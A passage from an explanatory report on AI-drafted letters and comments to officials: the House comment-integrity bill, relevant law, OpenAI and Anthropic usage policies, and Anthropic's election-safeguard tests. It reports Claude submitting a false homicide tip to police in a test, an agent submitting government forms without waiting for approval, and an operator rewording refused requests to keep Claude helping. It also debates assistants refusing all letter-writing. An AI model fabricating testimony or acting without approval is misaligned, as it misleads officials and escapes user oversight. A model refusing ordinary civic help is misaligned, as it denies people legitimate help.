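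The 2024 version let agencies post one representative copy of a mass comment if they stated how many copies they had received. Jamie Raskin, then the committee's senior Democrat, defended this option in the Congressional Record's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024), arguing that the count would still show the volume of public sentiment. Higgins's new bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), kept the option. Comer's replacement dropped it two days before the committee met, and the bill's wording does not explain the change very well.

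Dropping the single-copy option should have made the bill easier for Democrats to accept. If an agency posts only one of 5,000 copies, the other 4,999 signatories can't find their names in the docket, and neither can anyone whose name a campaign has forged. In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Higgins says that the committee changed the language to address the minority's concerns and that "no one should oppose this bill". Comer's statement still praises the "flexibility" the bill gives agencies, a word Republicans also used in 2024, when the bill included that option.

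Neither the committee's account nor Legis1 gives the Democrats' reasons. The most likely reason is that a different administration would now carry out the law. In 2024, Raskin supported the bill partly as a defence of rulemaking against people who wanted fewer regulations, and President Biden's OMB would have written the guidance. In 2026, President Trump's OMB would write it, and his agency heads would set the policies on "consideration" of computer-generated comments.

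Groups that support regulation distrust the current administration on this subject. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, criticises the Transportation Department's plan to draft rules with Google's Gemini. It also objects to an effort by DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting team, to have AI analyse public comments with limited input from staff. A Democrat with these worries could support a human check in principle and still vote against giving the administration's officials more discretion. But the memo is not a statement by the committee's Democrats, and ordinary partisanship may explain some of the votes.

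### Four comments under the bill's definition

Under the bill, a comment is computer-generated if its substance is "primarily generated by computer software" and not by a human being. "Substance" presumably means the comment's position, reasons and facts, not its wording. The difference matters in four invented examples.

The owner of a nail salon writes a comment on a chemical safety rule in Vietnamese, and an AI assistant translates it into English. The comment is not computer-generated, because all the substance is hers even though software chose every English word, but a detector might well flag it.

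Suppose a lorry driver dictates ten points about a rule on rest breaks, and an AI assistant turns them into a 600-word comment. The comment is probably not computer-generated either. But if the assistant adds four legal arguments to three facts from the driver, somebody has to decide which part is larger. The bill does not specify how to measure them, so "primarily" could refer to the number of arguments, their length or their importance.

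If a user types "write a comment against the new fishing quota" and submits the result, the comment is probably computer-generated, because the user supplied only the position and the software supplied all the reasons. That holds even if the user reads the comment carefully and agrees with every word. If only the position counted as substance, hardly any comment that a person requested would meet the definition.

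In one of the four cases, a campaign's director writes an argument, and software rewords it for 5,000 supporters who agree to send it. These are mass comments, because they are part of an organised submission of substantively identical comments from different signatories. They are not computer-generated, because a human supplied their substance, although they look the most automated of the four. If the software had devised the argument as well, they would also be computer-generated.

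All four pass the human check if a person submits them. The other provisions reach them as follows:

| Comment | Label as a mass comment | Agency policy | GAO report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | No | No | No |
| Draft from notes | No | Only if AI supplied most of the substance | Only if AI supplied most of the substance |
| Draft from one line | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5,000 rewordings | Yes, if the agency recognises them | Yes | Only if AI supplied the argument |

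A definition based on substance is fair to people who need help with English or with writing, but it is nearly impossible to apply from the text alone, because the agency never sees the notes or the prompt. The driver's comment and the one about fishing could look equally polished. To classify them, the agency would have to ask the commenters what they had told the assistant and trust their answers.

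The definition of a mass comment also leaves out similar comments that nobody organised. If 500 people separately ask the same assistant for help, as in the ferry example, their comments are not mass comments, although staff would take just as long to read them.

### How ACUS and the White House handled the same comments

In June 2021, the Administrative Conference adopted recommendations that describe computer-generated comments as ones whose substantive content comes from software rather than humans. This description is close to the bill's definition but lacks the word "primarily", so drafts written partly by software and partly by people are even harder to classify. The accompanying research report used a narrower concept, in which software also submitted the comment.

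Revesz's 2024 definition was much broader and covered comments generated "in part or in full" by a computer tool. All four examples would meet it, and so might a comment whose author accepted a few suggested sentences. The label had few consequences, however. Revesz mentioned that generative AI might help people who were new to the regulatory process, and saw the problem as the combination of computer-generated and mass comments. If agencies used such a broad definition to decide which comments to set aside, they would exclude the salon owner's comment.

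The three also differ on what an agency should do:

| | ACUS, 2021 | OIRA, 2024 | H.R. 9643 as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass comments | Use software to remove duplicates; consider posting one example and include the rest in the total | Provide agencies with such software | Label each one |
| Computer-generated comments | Flag or store separately those that the agency has identified | Add checks at submission | Adopt a policy |
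| Falsely attributed comments | Let people ask the agency to remove their names or the comments, even after the deadline | Share advice through a working group | No provision |

ACUS can only advise agencies, while the bill would bind them. But ACUS's advice on false attribution is the most useful item in the table, because it gives people whose names were misused a way to correct the docket. It does not require agencies to detect AI or verify identities in advance. However, people must first discover the comments filed in their names, which is easier when the agency posts every copy.

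Revesz reports that one agency successfully used the government's software to handle duplicates, reducing 300,000 comments on a proposed rule to 30,000 distinct ones. The software would help less with the 5,000 rewordings, and the bill's labels would presumably depend on similar software.

### False statements, impersonation and bots

Existing law punishes some kinds of deception in comments and letters, whether a person or an AI wrote them. The main federal provision, section 1001 of the criminal code, makes it a crime to lie to a federal agency. The lie must be knowing and wilful, and it must be material, meaning it could influence a decision. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison.

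Because a lie must be material to be an offence, someone who forges bare opinions has a possible defence, since agencies do not count votes. That defence is much weaker for someone who invents evidence, such as the fictitious social worker's account in Weiss's experiment. A lie can be material without changing the decision, so Pai's claim that the fake comments of 2017 had no effect on the FCC's decision would not have settled whether they were material.

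The knowledge requirement protects careless users. If an AI assistant makes up a neighbour who lost a job and the sender skims past the sentence, she has given the agency false information but probably hasn't lied. A company whose tool routinely makes up memories for its users has less of an excuse once someone has told it about the problem.

Section 1001 protects legislators less than it protects agencies. For Congress, it covers mainly administrative paperwork, such as claims for payment, and committee investigations. A letter forged in a constituent's name usually falls outside it. Nearly all mail to state legislators does too, because the section covers only matters within federal jurisdiction.

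State impersonation laws fill part of this gap. California makes it a misdemeanour to credibly impersonate someone online without their consent if the purpose is to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud. The victim must be a real person, so the law would cover an email sent to an air regulator in a stranger's name but not one sent in the name of an invented resident. A prosecutor would also have to prove the purpose, and a campaign could argue that it honestly believed it had consent. New York's criminal impersonation law similarly requires intent to gain a benefit or to injure or defraud someone.

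The attorney general's 2021 report on the net neutrality comments recommended that legislators strengthen impersonation laws for cases where someone impersonates many people to a government body. It also recommended requiring advocacy campaigns to take steps to ensure that consent is valid. This requirement would address the chain of contractors used in 2017.

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to communicate with someone in California online while intending to mislead them about its artificial identity. The law applies only when the deception is meant to promote a sale or "to influence a vote in an election". The election provision does not cover attempts to influence a legislator's vote on a bill or an air board's vote on furnaces.

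The law also defines a bot as an automated online account whose posts or actions are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person". Someone who has AI write an entire letter, then reads it and sends it from her own account, is not using a bot. Where the law applies, disclosing the bot is a complete defence.

Newer state laws on AI disclosure mostly protect consumers. In 2025 Maine prohibited businesses from using chatbots in ways that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they were dealing with a human, unless the business disclosed the bot. Utah narrowed its rule that year, so businesses in ordinary transactions have to disclose AI only when a consumer clearly asks. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the bots are AI if users could mistake them for people. Another California law requires large AI providers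 to mark the images, video and audio their systems generate, but not text.

These laws all concern people who are talking to a machine without realising it, or looking at something a machine made. None requires constituents to tell a senator that an AI assistant drafted their letters.

### Petition, anonymity and compelled disclosure

A law that did require this would raise constitutional questions. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech and the right to petition the government, and a letter to an official exercises both. The person who adopts a text and sends it has these rights whether or not the software does, just as a speech drafted by a speechwriter is still the president's.

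The right to petition does not include a right to a reply. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not oblige policymakers to listen, so a legislator may ignore every letter that looks AI-written, however unfair to some senders. Higgins nonetheless told the House in 2024 that human verification would safeguard the First Amendment right to take part in rulemaking, because automated comments can drown out people's own. Skerry opposes any solution that would stop individuals from using AI to write or edit their comments, although Public Citizen has "grave concerns" about bots that file fraudulent ones.

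Checking that a commenter is human is fairly easy to defend, since commenters don't have to reveal who they are. Requiring an identity document would be harder to defend. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), which involved a woman who had opposed a school tax, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Anonymity can matter just as much to an employee who tells a regulator about dangerous practices at work.

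The best precedent for stricter verification comes from Washington State. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the state could generally disclose the names of people who had signed a referendum petition, because disclosure helps expose fraud and mistakes. But those signatures had a legal effect, since enough of them would put a law on the ballot. Comments to an agency have no such effect, however many agree, so the government has less reason to demand proof of identity. The argument for verification would be stronger in a system where officials do tally the submissions.

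Compulsory AI disclosure also raises a problem because it would make people add a statement to their own political messages. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached charities. The information was true and relevant, but the state could have published it itself. A federal judge applied similar reasoning to AI in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), blocking most of a California law on deceptive election media, including its labelling rule for parody.

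Supporters of disclosure can cite *United States v. Harriss* (1954). The Supreme Court upheld a law that made paid lobbyists disclose their finances, and accepted that Congress could seek to expose pressure through "an artificially stimulated letter campaign". Supporters could also argue that a question on an agency's form is a condition of using that form, like a deadline, and burdens speech less than a rule about leaflets would.

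*Harriss* best supports a rule aimed at organisers. Recipients can't see who paid for 20,000 emails and would want to know, and one organiser can answer for all of them. A rule for individuals would have weaker legal support, and forgers would presumably ignore it. It would also be hard to draft. If it covered any use of AI, it would include translated comments, and if it covered only comments with "primarily" AI substance, honest people would have to guess whether theirs counted.

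H.R. 9643 avoids most of this dispute because the agency labels comments and commenters don't have to declare anything. An agency could still label someone's comment wrongly, and the bill provides no way to appeal.

### Why an agency must still answer a good point

The Supreme Court wrote in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that, under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". Courts generally treat a point as significant when, if correct, it would give the agency a reason to change the rule.

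Agencies have this duty because courts review their reasoning. For example, a proposed rule might require a carbon monoxide alarm that gives false readings above 2,000 metres, and one comment might point this out. If the agency issues the rule without addressing the comment, people in the mountains will get faulty alarms whether an engineer, a lobbyist or a language model noticed the fault. The agency could not defend the rule by showing that software wrote the objection.

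Failing to answer a concern raised in comments can put a rule at risk. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court put a major air pollution rule on hold because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably not given an adequate answer to commenters who asked whether the rule would still make sense if some of the states it covered dropped out.

Authorship does matter when an agency has to take the writer's word for something. Anyone can check an argument about altitude by testing an alarm. But an account by "a physician with 30 years' experience" depends on the physician's existence, and an agency that can't confirm it may give the account little weight. ACUS made a similar distinction for falsely attributed comments. It advised an agency that relies on one to put a version without the false name in the docket and to disclose the false attribution in the final rule.

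H.R. 9643 leaves this duty in place because it amends the E-Government Act of 2002, not the Administrative Procedure Act. The bill provides that nothing in it affects an agency's consideration of a mass comment, but it has no matching provision for computer-generated comments. An agency might argue that this omission allows it to adopt a policy of disregarding them. A court would probably reject that argument, since Congress is unlikely to repeal such a basic duty by omission, but adding "or computer-generated" to the provision would remove the doubt.

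The duty does expose agencies to a newer problem. They can answer five thousand versions of one argument with a single response, but an AI assistant can also produce 300 different objections to a rule in an afternoon, each with a plausible legal citation. Courts have long allowed agencies to pass over points that are vague, speculative or irrelevant, so most of the 300 may need no answer, but agency staff still have to find the few that do.

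## What AI companies allow their assistants to write and send

The law lets people send officials letters that AI wrote for them, but an AI company can forbid its customers to use its models that way. New rules from OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took effect in November 2026. Both companies forbid letters from invented constituents. Their rules differ most on organisations that want help with their members' letters, and neither company can easily check whether the members agreed.

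### The rules now in force

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid political campaigning, lobbying, spam and impersonation. A help page, OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. It bans "fake voter letters" and "fake comments". But it doesn't define lobbying, which is the more important term here because comments on rules and most letters to legislators are about policy, not elections.

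Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since November 12, has no general ban on lobbying or campaigning. It forbids automated messages to voters or officials "at scale that conceal their artificial origin". It also forbids hiding who sponsors a message meant to influence officials.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Banned but not defined | No general ban, but nobody may hide a message's sponsor |
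| Political campaigning | No messages at scale for or against candidates, parties or ballot measures | No general ban, but no false or misleading information |
| Impersonation | Banned | Banned, as are fake personas meant to mislead |
| Astroturfing | Banned | Banned, as is building or selling tools for it |
| Automated submission | A human must review submissions that materially affect someone's rights, safety or similar interests | No messages to officials at scale that hide their artificial origin; users answer for what their agents do |

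Google, which makes the Gemini models, has an elections page. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to handle the 2026 US midterms* (2026) notes that the page mentions generative AI several times but also covers other parts of the company. Because the page is about elections, it doesn't settle whether Gemini may write comments to regulators, such as one to an air regulator about furnaces.

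### From banning lobbying to banning deception

Anthropic used to be stricter than OpenAI is now. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, prohibited advocacy for any political "issue or position". It also banned lobbying, which it defined to include communicating directly with officials to sway opinion on specific legislation or policies. Read literally, the policy would have barred the dialysis patient from asking Claude for a letter to her state senator.

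Anthropic dropped its blanket ban in September 2025. It explained in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that the ban had seemed appropriate while the risks were unknown, but that users had found it hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The new rules were aimed at deception, disruption of democratic processes, and the targeting of voters.

The 2026 version relaxed one of these rules and expanded another. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compares the two texts and finds that the newer one drops the ban on personalised vote or campaign targeting and puts rules on deceptive campaigns, previously spread across four sections, into a new one. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company had caught state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and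 news sites.

OpenAI has banned campaigning since at least January 2024. Its changelog lists revisions in January 2024, January 2025, October 2025, and October 2026, none of which mentions lobbying. The company says it limits campaign uses to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. That would justify a temporary rule, but OpenAI hasn't given an end date.

A ban on lobbying also blocks honest people, while a ban on deception is hard to enforce because it depends on facts about the sender that the company usually doesn't have.

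### Three requests

The dialysis patient's letter about her bus route complies with Anthropic's political rules. The only possible problem is in the section on fraud, where Anthropic forbids users to submit "AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution". Taken literally, that might require her to credit Claude. But the 2024 version of this rule banned plagiarism and "academic dishonesty", so it is probably still meant for essays and professional work.

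OpenAI's ban on lobbying is harder to reconcile with a citizen's letter to her senator, since she is trying to influence a public decision. But OpenAI almost certainly doesn't mean to ban such letters, though a definition of lobbying would settle the question. It supports what it calls responsible civic use and lets people draft speeches and talking points that a person will deliver. ChatGPT also readily wrote a comment on a proposed rule when Brookings tried it in 2023.

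Suppose a tenants' association has 500 members who have agreed to write to legislators about a rent bill, and it wants to use AI to write a different letter for each. This is lobbying in the ordinary sense, so OpenAI's rules probably forbid it. The rules would definitely forbid it if the association were supporting a ballot measure instead, because the help page rules out individualised campaign messages "even if a human reviews them". The members' consent makes no difference in either case.

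Under Anthropic's rules, the answer depends on how the association runs the campaign. Five hundred letters may well count as "at scale", but they are less clearly "automated" if each member reads a draft and sends it personally. It is also unclear whether failing to mention a letter's artificial origin counts as concealing it. Anthropic wrote "intentionally conceal" in the rule about sponsors but left out "intentionally" in the rule about messages to officials, which could mean that silence counts as concealment there.

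Varying the letters is honest if each one differs because it includes what that member told the association about their rent. But if the association varies them to make staff think that 500 people wrote independently, it is hiding a common source, which looks like astroturfing even though every member is real. Two sentences in each letter, one naming the association and one mentioning the AI, would remove most of the doubt.

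Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid using their models to write letters from invented constituents. The ban would also cover repeating the Cornell experiment today with either company's models. Anthropic exempts authorised security research from its rules on hacking, but its section on deceptive campaigns has no such exemption. OpenAI can approve exceptions for particular partners.

The rule is clear, but a model can apply it only if it has information showing that the constituents are invented. Someone who asks for "ten sample letters from worried residents" may be training new caseworkers, writing a novel or planning to send forged letters.

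### What the rules leave to the model

Usage policies bind the people who use a model. If a patient asks for an honest letter and the assistant invents a neighbour who lost a job, the patient has done nothing wrong by asking, and the policies contain no guidance for the assistant on how to avoid the mistake.

Both companies have separate documents about how they want their models to behave, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Under the constitution, Claude should treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). Anthropic teaches this by rewarding suitable responses during training, then repeats the instruction in the system prompt, the text the model receives at the start of every conversation on Claude.ai.

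By that principle, a supporter and an opponent of the Paramount merger should get equally good letters. But the system prompt applies only to Claude.ai. Letters from a tool that another business builds on Claude would depend on the model's training and the business's own instructions, which a campaign has an obvious reason to make one-sided.

Equal treatment also doesn't resolve the tenants' association case. A model could write 500 letters for the tenants and 500 for the landlords, and legislators might still be misled about both groups.

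### Tests of political requests

Anthropic has published tests of how its models respond to political requests. The tests are about elections, and the examples it gives don't include letters to officials, but no closer guide is available.

The April 2026 tests used 600 prompts, half of them harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half legitimate, such as requests for campaign content or civic engagement resources. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately to 99.8 percent, making about one mistake.

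A perfect score on 300 harmful prompts still leaves room for some failures. If p is the chance that the model complies with a harmful request of this kind, the highest value that fits the result at 95 percent confidence is given by

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$$

so p could be as high as 1 percent. At that rate, a forger who made 10,000 separate requests would get about 100 letters.

The prompts were also already labeled as harmful or legitimate. The tenants' association's request fits neither category, so a model could score 100 percent and still handle that request badly.

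Anthropic's longer tests, which are closer to how a forger would work, simulate conversations in which someone builds an influence operation step by step, using fake personas or fabricated content. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 94 percent of the time. Both failed far more often than on single prompts, probably because each step can look harmless on its own.

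Anthropic tested whether models could plan and run a whole influence campaign without human prompting. With training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks, though Anthropic judged they would still need substantial human direction in practice.

Anthropic tests whether Claude treats political sides alike by comparing its responses to prompts from across the spectrum. A model that wrote a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other would score poorly. Opus 4.7 scored 95 percent and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, but it has published the method and the prompts so that others can repeat the tests.

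Researchers could easily design a similar test for letters. They could give an assistant the same sender and facts, ask for one letter supporting a bill and one opposing it, and compare how often it refused and how strongly it argued for each side. They would have to check accuracy separately, because an assistant that invented a childhood memory for both letters would still appear even-handed.

### What a company can't see

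Suppose two customers each upload 500 names and ask an AI assistant to write a letter in each name. One is a tenants' association whose members have consented, and the other bought its list. Their prompts could be identical, and the assistant can't see consent forms kept elsewhere.

Users promise under Anthropic's terms of service that the actions they direct Claude to take won't break the company's policy or the law. This gives the company grounds to act against a user who lied, but the company learns nothing from the promise about the 500 people. LCX's clients had a similar promise in 2017.

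Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002 percent of 250,000 conversations from one week, or at most about five, included requests that violated the company's election integrity policies. This suggests that blatant requests are rare, but the figure would not include a forged letter that looked like an ordinary one.

Unlike the officials who receive the letters, AI companies can see an operation while someone is still building it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted. In one, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, and more than 250 fake accounts on X promoted them. Most of the articles drew little response from real readers. In another operation, someone delivered ghostwritten testimony at a live session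 of the United Nations Human Rights Council.

Anthropic's examples include only operations it caught, and it acknowledges that it can no longer observe an operation once it goes live. It then relies on public reporting and data from other companies. Refusals didn't always stop people. When Claude refused to help with parts of an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, the operator negotiated blander wording and kept building.

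OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Other accounts then posted the comments on X as if they came from ordinary Americans, with little effect. A sincere resident might ask ChatGPT for exactly the same comment. OpenAI identified the operators partly through work reports they had uploaded to ChatGPT for editing, and few forgers will expose themselves this way.

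Usage rules are harder to enforce when an advocacy platform builds a letter tool on an AI company's model, because the company can see the platform's requests but not whether a supporter pressed the button. OpenAI requires prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, but not for applications that only use a model to power their features, so a letter tool would usually not need approval. Anthropic's policy covers both the businesses that build such products and their end users, but in practice Anthropic has to rely heavily on the businesses to police those users.

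Companies can't control how people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, as Weiss did with GPT-2. In January 2024 OpenAI banned a developer that had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a presidential candidate, for a group supporting him. According to *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, the group reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model. Stricter rules at the big companies could push determined forgers to open models too, while most people who just wanted help with a letter would stay and follow the rules.

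Companies can also punish the wrong people. Until November, Anthropic's policy provided for action if the company learned of a violation. Rijo points out that suspicion is now enough, although the company can now also respond with a warning. A suspension in the week of the vote would be serious for the tenants' association. Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* promised careful human review before suspensions, but a reviewer would still see only the prompts and the account's activity. Asking the association for evidence of consent would be more useful.

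### Drafting and sending

An assistant that only drafts leaves a person at least one chance to catch its mistakes, as Antell did when the merger letter reached her email account. An agent that can fill in and submit a web form removes that chance unless its designers add a step for human review.

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police during one of Anthropic's own tests. The company had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a police page that described the murder and had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the submission: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The page contained no description of the killer.

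The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic disclosed the incident on October 9, almost twelve weeks after it happened, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The company has suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.

Nobody involved wanted to deceive the police. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not forbidden submitting forms. Claude was able to send the false tip because the list of forbidden actions was incomplete, as any such list will be. The form could as easily have been for comments on a proposed rule, and a made-up account of an accident might have stayed in the docket.

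Requiring the user to approve every submission works better than a longer list because it doesn't depend on predicting what might go wrong. The user should see the final text, the recipient and the name on it. A user who tells an agent to "comment on the fishing quota for me" hasn't yet agreed to any particular comment. For letters on behalf of many people, each person would have to approve their own, since the organiser can't know whether a sentence about someone's rent is true.

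OpenAI requires human review only for high-stakes submissions, which would probably include an application for benefits but not a public comment about fireworks. Anthropic makes users responsible for what their agents do but doesn't require them to approve each form.

Telling the agent to wait for approval may not be enough either. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports a separate incident in which Anthropic's model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping first. Anthropic already has a stricter rule for hazardous machinery connected to Claude. The machinery's operating limits must be "enforced by the equipment or a controller independent of model output". A browser could similarly lock a web form's submit button until the user has read and approved the text.

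## Whether an assistant should decline, disclose or limit its help

Company rules leave many ordinary requests for letters undecided, so a lot depends on how the assistant itself responds. It could decline to write to officials at all, help but disclose that AI took part, or limit its help to expressing what one real person thinks. Five invented requests make it easier to compare these positions:

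- A roofer whose first language is Portuguese explains in halting English why a proposed rule on heat at work should cover time spent on ladders. He asks for a clear comment.
- A driver types "write an angry letter to my MP about potholes" and nothing else.
- A hospice charity wants a template letter about its funding for supporters to send.
- A consultant wants 5,000 versions of a letter against a bottle-deposit scheme, worded so that nobody can tell they come from one campaign.
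- A man wants a letter objecting to a building plan, signed with his neighbour's name.

### Declining to draft letters

The argument for declining has four premises:

1. Officials use letters and comments as evidence of what people think and how much they care.
2. An assistant lets anyone produce convincing letters at almost no cost, which makes letters weaker evidence of both.
3. Staff still have to read them, so other people's letters get less attention.
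4. Each draft adds a little to this harm, and an assistant that writes millions of drafts adds a lot.

If all this is right, the assistant should turn down all five requests.

Brookings supports the starting point by arguing that democracy depends partly on governments responding to people's preferences, and that AI text threatens the channels that carry those preferences. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns that generative AI can produce unique letters from fake constituents on a massive scale, which makes attempts to skew officials' view of public opinion much harder to detect. But that warning doesn't apply to the roofer, who is a real constituent. Anthropic's former ban on lobbying and OpenAI's current one come closer to the full conclusion.

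Although one driver can reasonably say that a single letter makes no difference, a company whose model writes letters for a million drivers can't say that about their combined effect.

It is less certain that AI drafting crowds out other people. British caseworkers report an onslaught of AI-assisted mail, but Corpus and colleagues found that participation on Change.org stayed about the same after the site offered an AI drafting tool. A letter takes less commitment than a petition, so the number of letters may well rise more.

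The bigger problem is that declining would mostly stop sincere people rather than forgers. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders published on Schneier on Security, points out that highly capable models can run on a laptop and that nobody can turn the technology off. Suppose that 1,000 people with real views each ask an assistant for a letter, and one contractor asks for 1,000 forged ones. If the assistant helps everybody, half of the 2,000 letters are forgeries. If it declines everybody, perhaps half of the sincere people give up, while the contractor installs an open-weight model in an afternoon and still produces all 1,000 forgeries. Officials then receive 1,500 letters, two-thirds of them forged, which makes the mail worse evidence of public opinion than if the assistant had helped everybody.

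This result depends on the contractor being more persistent than the others, which seems likely because the contractor is paid. It doesn't justify helping with forgeries the assistant can recognise, since refusing those hinders no honest person, even if a determined forger soon finds another tool.

Declining to help also conflicts with the idea that everyone should be able to petition the government. Soon after New York's 2021 report on fake net neutrality comments, Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* argued that agencies must not treat comments from the public like fraudulent ones. It called public participation especially critical for communities of colour. The Center for Progressive Reform adds that individuals' views are often relevant to an agency's decision even when they contain no new data, and that the law expressly invites them.

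The constitutional right to petition restrains governments, not AI companies. A company that declined to help a roofer with his comment would not violate his rights, and he could still send one he wrote himself. His comment would be worse, though, while the firms that employ roofers would go on hiring consultants. Schneier on Security argues that the rich and powerful have long paid writers to turn their ideas into persuasive prose, so it is good if more people can get the same help. There is evidence that complaints to banks do better when they are edited with AI, which supports this argument, at least for letters about an individual's problem.

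### The precedent of legal ghostwriting

Lawyers have argued for decades about whether a lawyer who ghostwrites court papers for someone representing themselves should disclose it. In 1978 the American Bar Association considered extensive undisclosed help improper if the person falsely appeared to have had no substantial professional assistance, according to the Tennessee Board of Professional Responsibility's *2007-F-153* (2007). The association withdrew its opposition in 2007, as NYCLA's *Committee on Professional Ethics Opinion 742* recounts. Its new opinion, *Undisclosed Legal Assistance to Pro Se Litigants* (2007), allows lawyers to help prepare written submissions without disclosing their help.

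The ABA Journal's *Seeing Ghosts* quotes the American Bar Association's reasoning that help behind the scenes "is not material to the merits of the litigation". A judge decides whether a claim is sound, and that doesn't depend on who wrote it.

This reasoning applies well to the roofer's comment, because the agency needs to know whether people on ladders overheat, and it doesn't matter much who chose the English words. It applies less well to the letter about potholes. The MP may use that letter to judge the driver as well as the road, and take two furious pages as a sign that the driver spent an evening writing them. The help is then material because it gives the MP a false impression of how much the driver cares.

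The comparison with lawyers has other limits. A lawyer answers to a professional body and can write for only so many clients, while an assistant can draft thousands of letters in an hour. Some rules for human ghostwriters provide accountability by regulating the writer rather than the text. In the Indian state of Rajasthan, petition-typists must have a seal engraved with their name and licence number and keep a register of the documents they type and the fees they charge, under rules published by LatestLaws. Punjab licenses petition-writers in two grades, under rules published on Indian Kanoon. A court can therefore find out who produced a document without making the petitioner apologise for needing help.

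Rhodes (2013), in *Giving Up the Ghost*, criticises a 1993 Alaska opinion that allowed lawyers to draft documents without disclosing it, so that they could help people on low incomes, but concedes that its justification has a "moral allure". *Ghostwriting Controversy* describes a compromise in which the lawyer doesn't sign the document but must write "Prepared with the assistance of counsel" on it. A letter to an official could include a similar line about an AI assistant.

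### Disclosing the assistant's part

The case for including a line disclosing AI help depends on three claims: that officials can weigh a text better if they know how it was written, that the sender can tell them in a sentence, and that the sentence informs officials more than it harms honest senders. The third claim is doubtful. The first two are fairly plausible, though officials need the information much less for an argument than for a personal account.

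It isn't obvious how much AI help should call for disclosure. A label that said only "written with AI" would apply to both the roofer's comment and the consultant's 5,000 letters, though the two are very different. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) asked 727 people to imagine being either the reader or the writer of a piece of writing and decide whether disclosure was necessary. They were more likely to say it was when the writer couldn't easily have managed without the AI or had used its text with few changes. The writer's effort had no detectable effect.

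Readers and writers disagreed most when the AI had taken the lead. With the study's other factors at their low settings, the odds that a writer considered disclosure necessary, relative to a reader's odds, were

$$e^{-1.593}\approx 0.20 \quad\text{when the AI led, and}\quad e^{-1.593+1.547}\approx 0.96 \quad\text{when the writer steered it.}$$

People who steer the AI towards a purpose of their own agree almost exactly with their readers about disclosure, while people who let it lead are far less inclined to disclose than their readers would like. The study's scenarios covered writing such as job applications, tutorials and stories, not letters to officials. If the same pattern holds for those letters, a sender like the driver who typed one line about potholes would be the least likely to mention using AI, even though an MP would most want to know about it in that case.

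Fang and colleagues conclude that a yes-or-no label is not enough. A roofer could instead write, "I described the problem and an AI assistant put it into better English." This takes a few seconds and gives the agency the information it needs. Requiring this much detail from everyone would create another obstacle for people who find writing hard, and would raise the constitutional problems of compelled speech.

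### How readers treat labelled text

In most experiments, disclosing AI use reduces trust in the person who discloses it. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) summarises 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 percent when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20 percent. Trust fell even when people disclosed that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had checked the result. Schilke and Reimann (2025) report in *The transparency dilemma* that making disclosure mandatory did not prevent the loss either.

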